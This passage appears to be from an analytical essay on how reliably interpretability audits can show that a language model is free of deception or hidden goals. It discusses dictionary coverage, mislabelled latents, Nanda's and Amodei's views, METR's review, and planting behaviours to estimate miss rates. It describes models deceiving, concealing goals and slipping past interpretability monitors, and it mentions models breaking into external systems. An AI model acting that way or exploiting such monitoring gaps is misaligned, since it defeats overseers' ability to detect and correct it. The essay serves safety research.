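These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows either number for a real model. The starting estimate also matters a lot. Someone who starts at 50% is still at 29% after a clean search that had a 60% chance of noticing a problem, so two people could accept the same audit and disagree about whether to release the model.

Assuming no false alarms is generous too. If the auditors also flagged 30% of harmless models, a clean search would leave a 6% chance of danger instead of 4.3%, and only 18% of flagged models would be dangerous. Researchers can reduce false alarms by running more experiments on the latents that caused them, but they can't do this for a danger they missed because the dictionary lacks the latent.

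### Coverage of what matters

The 60% in the example is the chance that auditors notice the feature, which is lower than the chance that the catalogue contains it. The latent also has to fire on the text the auditors use, and they have to recognise the feature from the latent's description. If the catalogue has a 60% chance of containing the feature, the latent has a 50% chance of firing, and the auditors have a 70% chance of recognising the feature, the chance that they notice it is only 21%. A clean search then lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 8.1%.

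Average coverage can also hide very poor coverage of rare features. If a model has 600 common features and 400 rare ones, a dictionary with latents for 570 of the common ones and 30 of the rare ones covers 60% of all features but only 7.5% of the rare ones. Dangerous features may well be among the rare ones. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary tends to lack concepts that seldom come up in text, and even some London boroughs were missing from that model's dictionary.

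A dangerous feature can also be in the dictionary in a form that auditors don't recognise. Its activity may be divided among several latents, as when a latent for "short" does part of what the one for "starts with S" would otherwise do. Its label may also be wrong. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the Sonnet study, objects to naming latents after the examples on which they fire most strongly. According to Anthropic's own automatic ratings, the text on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires typically has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only when the latent fires very strongly, which the post estimates by eye from a graph to be less than 10% of its activity.

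This is a minor problem for someone making a model talk about bridges, who can turn the latent up as far as they like. It's more serious for someone searching the labels for danger, since a latent with a harmless name could be doing something else most of the time. One commenter on the post replied that strong activity matters more to the model's predictions than weak activity, which is true on average. But the same commenter pointed out that weak activity in several latents at once could in principle represent deception, which wouldn't appear in any of their labels.

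The post also checked whether safety-related latents persist as dictionaries grow. It compared 22 of them from Sonnet's dictionary of 1 million latents with the latents Anthropic had published from the dictionary of 34 million, and found counterparts for 7. The 15 without counterparts included latents for phishing, betrayal and secretly watching someone. This count probably exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic published only a selection of the larger dictionary's latents. Another commenter was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing ones. But an auditor who relied on the published list would have found no entry for phishing, even though the smaller dictionary had one.

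### Models need a concept of deception

A catalogue with no latents for dangerous concepts would be strange, because a model needs such concepts to follow a spy novel. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had latents for villainous plots to take over the world, for people planning terrorist attacks and for things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath. If a dictionary had no deception latent, it would most likely be incomplete.

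A deception latent may show only that the model can represent deception, so auditors have to find out how the model uses that representation. A clean result then means something like "the deception latents didn't fire while the model was talking to users, except when the conversation was about deception". This is much more informative than searching the latents' labels, but it covers only the conversations the auditors examined. If a model deceives people only when it has access to a company's payroll, and no test involves a payroll, the audit will miss the deception however good the dictionary is.

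The original plan for enumerative safety included claims about circuits. In principle, such claims could cover untested situations as well as tested ones, but current attribution graphs have too many gaps to support them.

### Amodei's brain scan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for a broad examination of models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as doctors do with an MRI. Amodei argued that a model might learn during training to deceive people, and that asking it is an unreliable way to find out.

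Clean results from a scan like this would be valuable, because "a high probability of finding" problems means a high $d$. Amodei acknowledged that such a scan was far away. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. At a billion, coverage would be about 3%, or closer to 1% without the dead latents. If the chance of noticing a danger were also 3%, a clean search would lower a 10% probability of danger to 9.7%. He also acknowledged that even a full list of concepts and circuits would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

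According to the essay, Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He worried that AI might advance too quickly to allow that much time.

As of December 2026, part of the plan is in place. Anthropic has examined the internals of several models before release, and some of what it found affected how it trained them. But we can't tell whether these examinations catch most problems without some idea of how many they miss, and the known misses, such as the hidden goal in the auditing rematch and the missing grader latent in Mythos Preview, are not reassuring. Decomposing models completely is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Anthropic could still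 meet the goal without doing so, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is close to meeting it.

In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to the test set in machine learning, the data that developers hold back from training and use to check the model. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what interpretability tools show, because the model could learn to produce innocent-looking activity. He adds that they should avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, since every correction passes a little information from the test into the training.

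Anthropic kept to the first rule with Mythos Preview, but it sometimes fixed training problems that its latents had revealed. This seems sensible, since the problems were real, but it makes a later clean result from the same latents slightly less convincing. If developers keep changing the training until the latents no longer show a problem, they may have removed the problem, or they may have selected for a version of it that those latents don't detect.

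### Can anyone prove a negative?

A month after Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, disputed the idea that interpretability is a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, a view he had once held. He finds the reasoning behind it simple and compelling. A clever enough deceptive AI can imitate good behaviour perfectly, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objects that people who reason this way judge behavioural tests strictly and interpretability leniently, though interpretability has deep problems of its own. Superposition and the errors of current tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

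One of these problems is proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%. He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests will reach that against a superintelligence without a breakthrough. He excludes a future in which large numbers of AI researchers work on the problem, because he can't predict what they would achieve.

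One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit. They then wouldn't have to prove that the unknown part was safe. Another commenter agreed in principle but thought that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Even when every latent in a dictionary has a label, the dictionary's reconstruction isn't fully understood, because the exact strengths of the latents could carry information that nobody has explained. The reduced model would also have to remain useful, and GPT-4 became much weaker when it ran on such reconstructions.

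Another commenter in the discussion argued that interpretability needs to show only whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling, which doesn't require a full list of features. The argument assumes that a model that is close to aligned will either help its developers align its successors or secretly protect its own goals, and that both tendencies reinforce themselves. If that premise is right, a partial catalogue might be enough, much as a survey can track opinion without asking everyone. But the premise is a big assumption, and a measure that misses the most careful deceivers would show a low level of deception even if deception were high and rising.

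Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also in May 2025. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that it may be impossible to explain their behaviour in terms of their parts briefly enough for a person to understand. They would rather start with patterns of activity across the whole network. If they are right, danger could come from interactions among thousands of features that each look harmless, so even a complete catalogue that showed nothing dangerous would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

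I don't think their alternative solves the problem of absence.

Researchers usually find a network-wide pattern by comparing the model's activity on texts that do and don't involve some concept, so they have to name the concept first. A check that catches some problems other checks miss can be worth running even if it doesn't explain the whole model.

### One imperfect check among several

Nanda reaches roughly this conclusion. He wants developers to combine many flawed safeguards, and he values interpretability partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. If the errors do differ, a combination will catch dangers that a single method would miss. For example, if a behavioural test and a search of the model's internals would each notice a danger 60% of the time, and their misses are independent, at least one of them would notice it 84% of the time.

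| How the two checks are related | Danger that both miss | Probability of danger after two clean results (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| They miss the same cases | 40% | 4.3% |
| The second catches a fifth of what the first misses | 32% | 3.4% |
| They miss cases independently | 16% | 1.7% |

We have reason to expect some independence, because developers train models heavily to give good answers but put much less direct pressure on the activations. One commenter on Nanda's post noted that this may make internals more useful for released models than experiments suggest, because researchers don't polish the outputs of their experimental models as much.

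But both checks can miss the same feature. If auditors look for suspicious latents only in the transcripts of their behavioural tests, both checks will miss a feature that never fires in those tests. Running the dictionary on transcripts of real use, or on text unlike the tests, would make the search for latents more independent of the tests than training a larger dictionary for the same transcripts.

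Nanda is more hopeful about the systems that come before superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if developers get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident this system isn't sabotaging us". Replying to Nanda's post, another researcher, who compared the field with neuroscience, warned that people might become overconfident that their methods catch everything and base decisions on that belief. Few audits report the numbers needed to judge whether several clean results justify being "pretty confident".

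### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a formal claim of absence, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. Anthropic supports this with four further claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. It lists several limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

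In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

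That last point is about whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a more dangerous model. If they would probably have given the same reassuring result, that result should change few people's minds. METR agreed mainly because of what the models couldn't do, so evidence from inside them can't have been the main support for its conclusion, though this doesn't show that the internal evidence was worthless. METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the interpretability tools itself.

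An argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model. It depends partly on another claim that something is absent, because Anthropic has to argue that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. As models become more capable, developers will need better evidence about what is and isn't happening inside them, and will need to know how often their methods miss things.

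### Dictionaries trained on chosen dangers

Training a dictionary on text where a rare danger appears often can improve the chance of noticing it. A commenter on the Sonnet study described a dictionary whose latents were all about chess. It had been trained only on chess data, from a model that had itself been trained further on chess. The auditing games also suggest that the training text matters, because the dictionary that had no latent for the hidden goal had never been trained on documents about that goal.

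*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* led to a suggestion for measuring this effect by training dictionaries on mixtures of English and Arabic and raising the share of Arabic until an Arabic latent appears. The same experiment with a rare safety concept would show how much relevant text a dictionary needs before a latent for that concept appears. It could also help show whether the frequency rule depends on the dictionary's training data or the model's.

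Choosing the text is difficult. Stories about deceptive robots would probably produce good latents for such stories, but not necessarily for a model's own deception. To find what is active when a model deceives someone, the training data should include activations from a model doing that, and developers may have few examples. Transcripts of real incidents would help, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave might too.

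A targeted dictionary also doesn't make unlisted dangers easier to notice. Suppose half of the 10% risk comes from dangers on the developers' list and half from dangers nobody has thought of. A targeted dictionary raises the chance of noticing a listed danger from 10% to 90%, while the chance for an unlisted one stays at 10%. A search that finds nothing then lowers the total risk to about 5.3%, compared with 9.1% without the targeted dictionary, but nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from dangers that aren't on the list.

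### Planting behaviours and counting the misses

Researchers can measure the unknown $d$, and so estimate how often a method misses things, by planting hidden behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them. The auditing games were a start, but each used a single hidden goal, so researchers would learn little about how well the method works on other goals by repeating a game with more auditors.

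The number of planted behaviours needed depends on the lowest detection rate we would accept. If the true detection rate is $d$, the chance of finding all $n$ planted behaviours is $d^n$. If we rule out rates for which this chance is below 5%, the lowest plausible rate after a perfect score is $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Planted behaviours, all found | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
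| 20 | 86% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

To support the 99.9% that Nanda mentions, auditors would have to find about 3,000 planted behaviours without missing one. Even 300 would be a large project, though AI agents could do much of the planting and searching. An estimate based on a few dozen would still be much better than none.

The figures apply only to dangers that resemble the planted ones, and planted behaviours may be easier to find. Researchers usually add them with short, narrow training, and model diffing worked much better on that kind of training than on Anthropic's full post-training. Suppose auditors find 95% of planted behaviours but only 47.5% of natural ones. If the risk was 10% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to 5.5%, but someone who used the 95% figure would think it had fallen to about 0.6%.

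Better tests could narrow this gap. One team could plant the behaviours and another could search for them without knowing what they are. Some of the models should be left unaltered to measure false alarms. The planted behaviours should include rare ones that appear only in unusual situations, and some that the model has learned to hide from the tools. Amodei's point about test sets applies here too. If auditors adjust their method until it finds every planted behaviour, they need new behaviours to measure how well it works.

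Real incidents can serve the same purpose as planted ones. Anthropic's search for cases of its models breaking into external computer systems is an example from outside interpretability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%, and the people who designed the second search already knew about all four.
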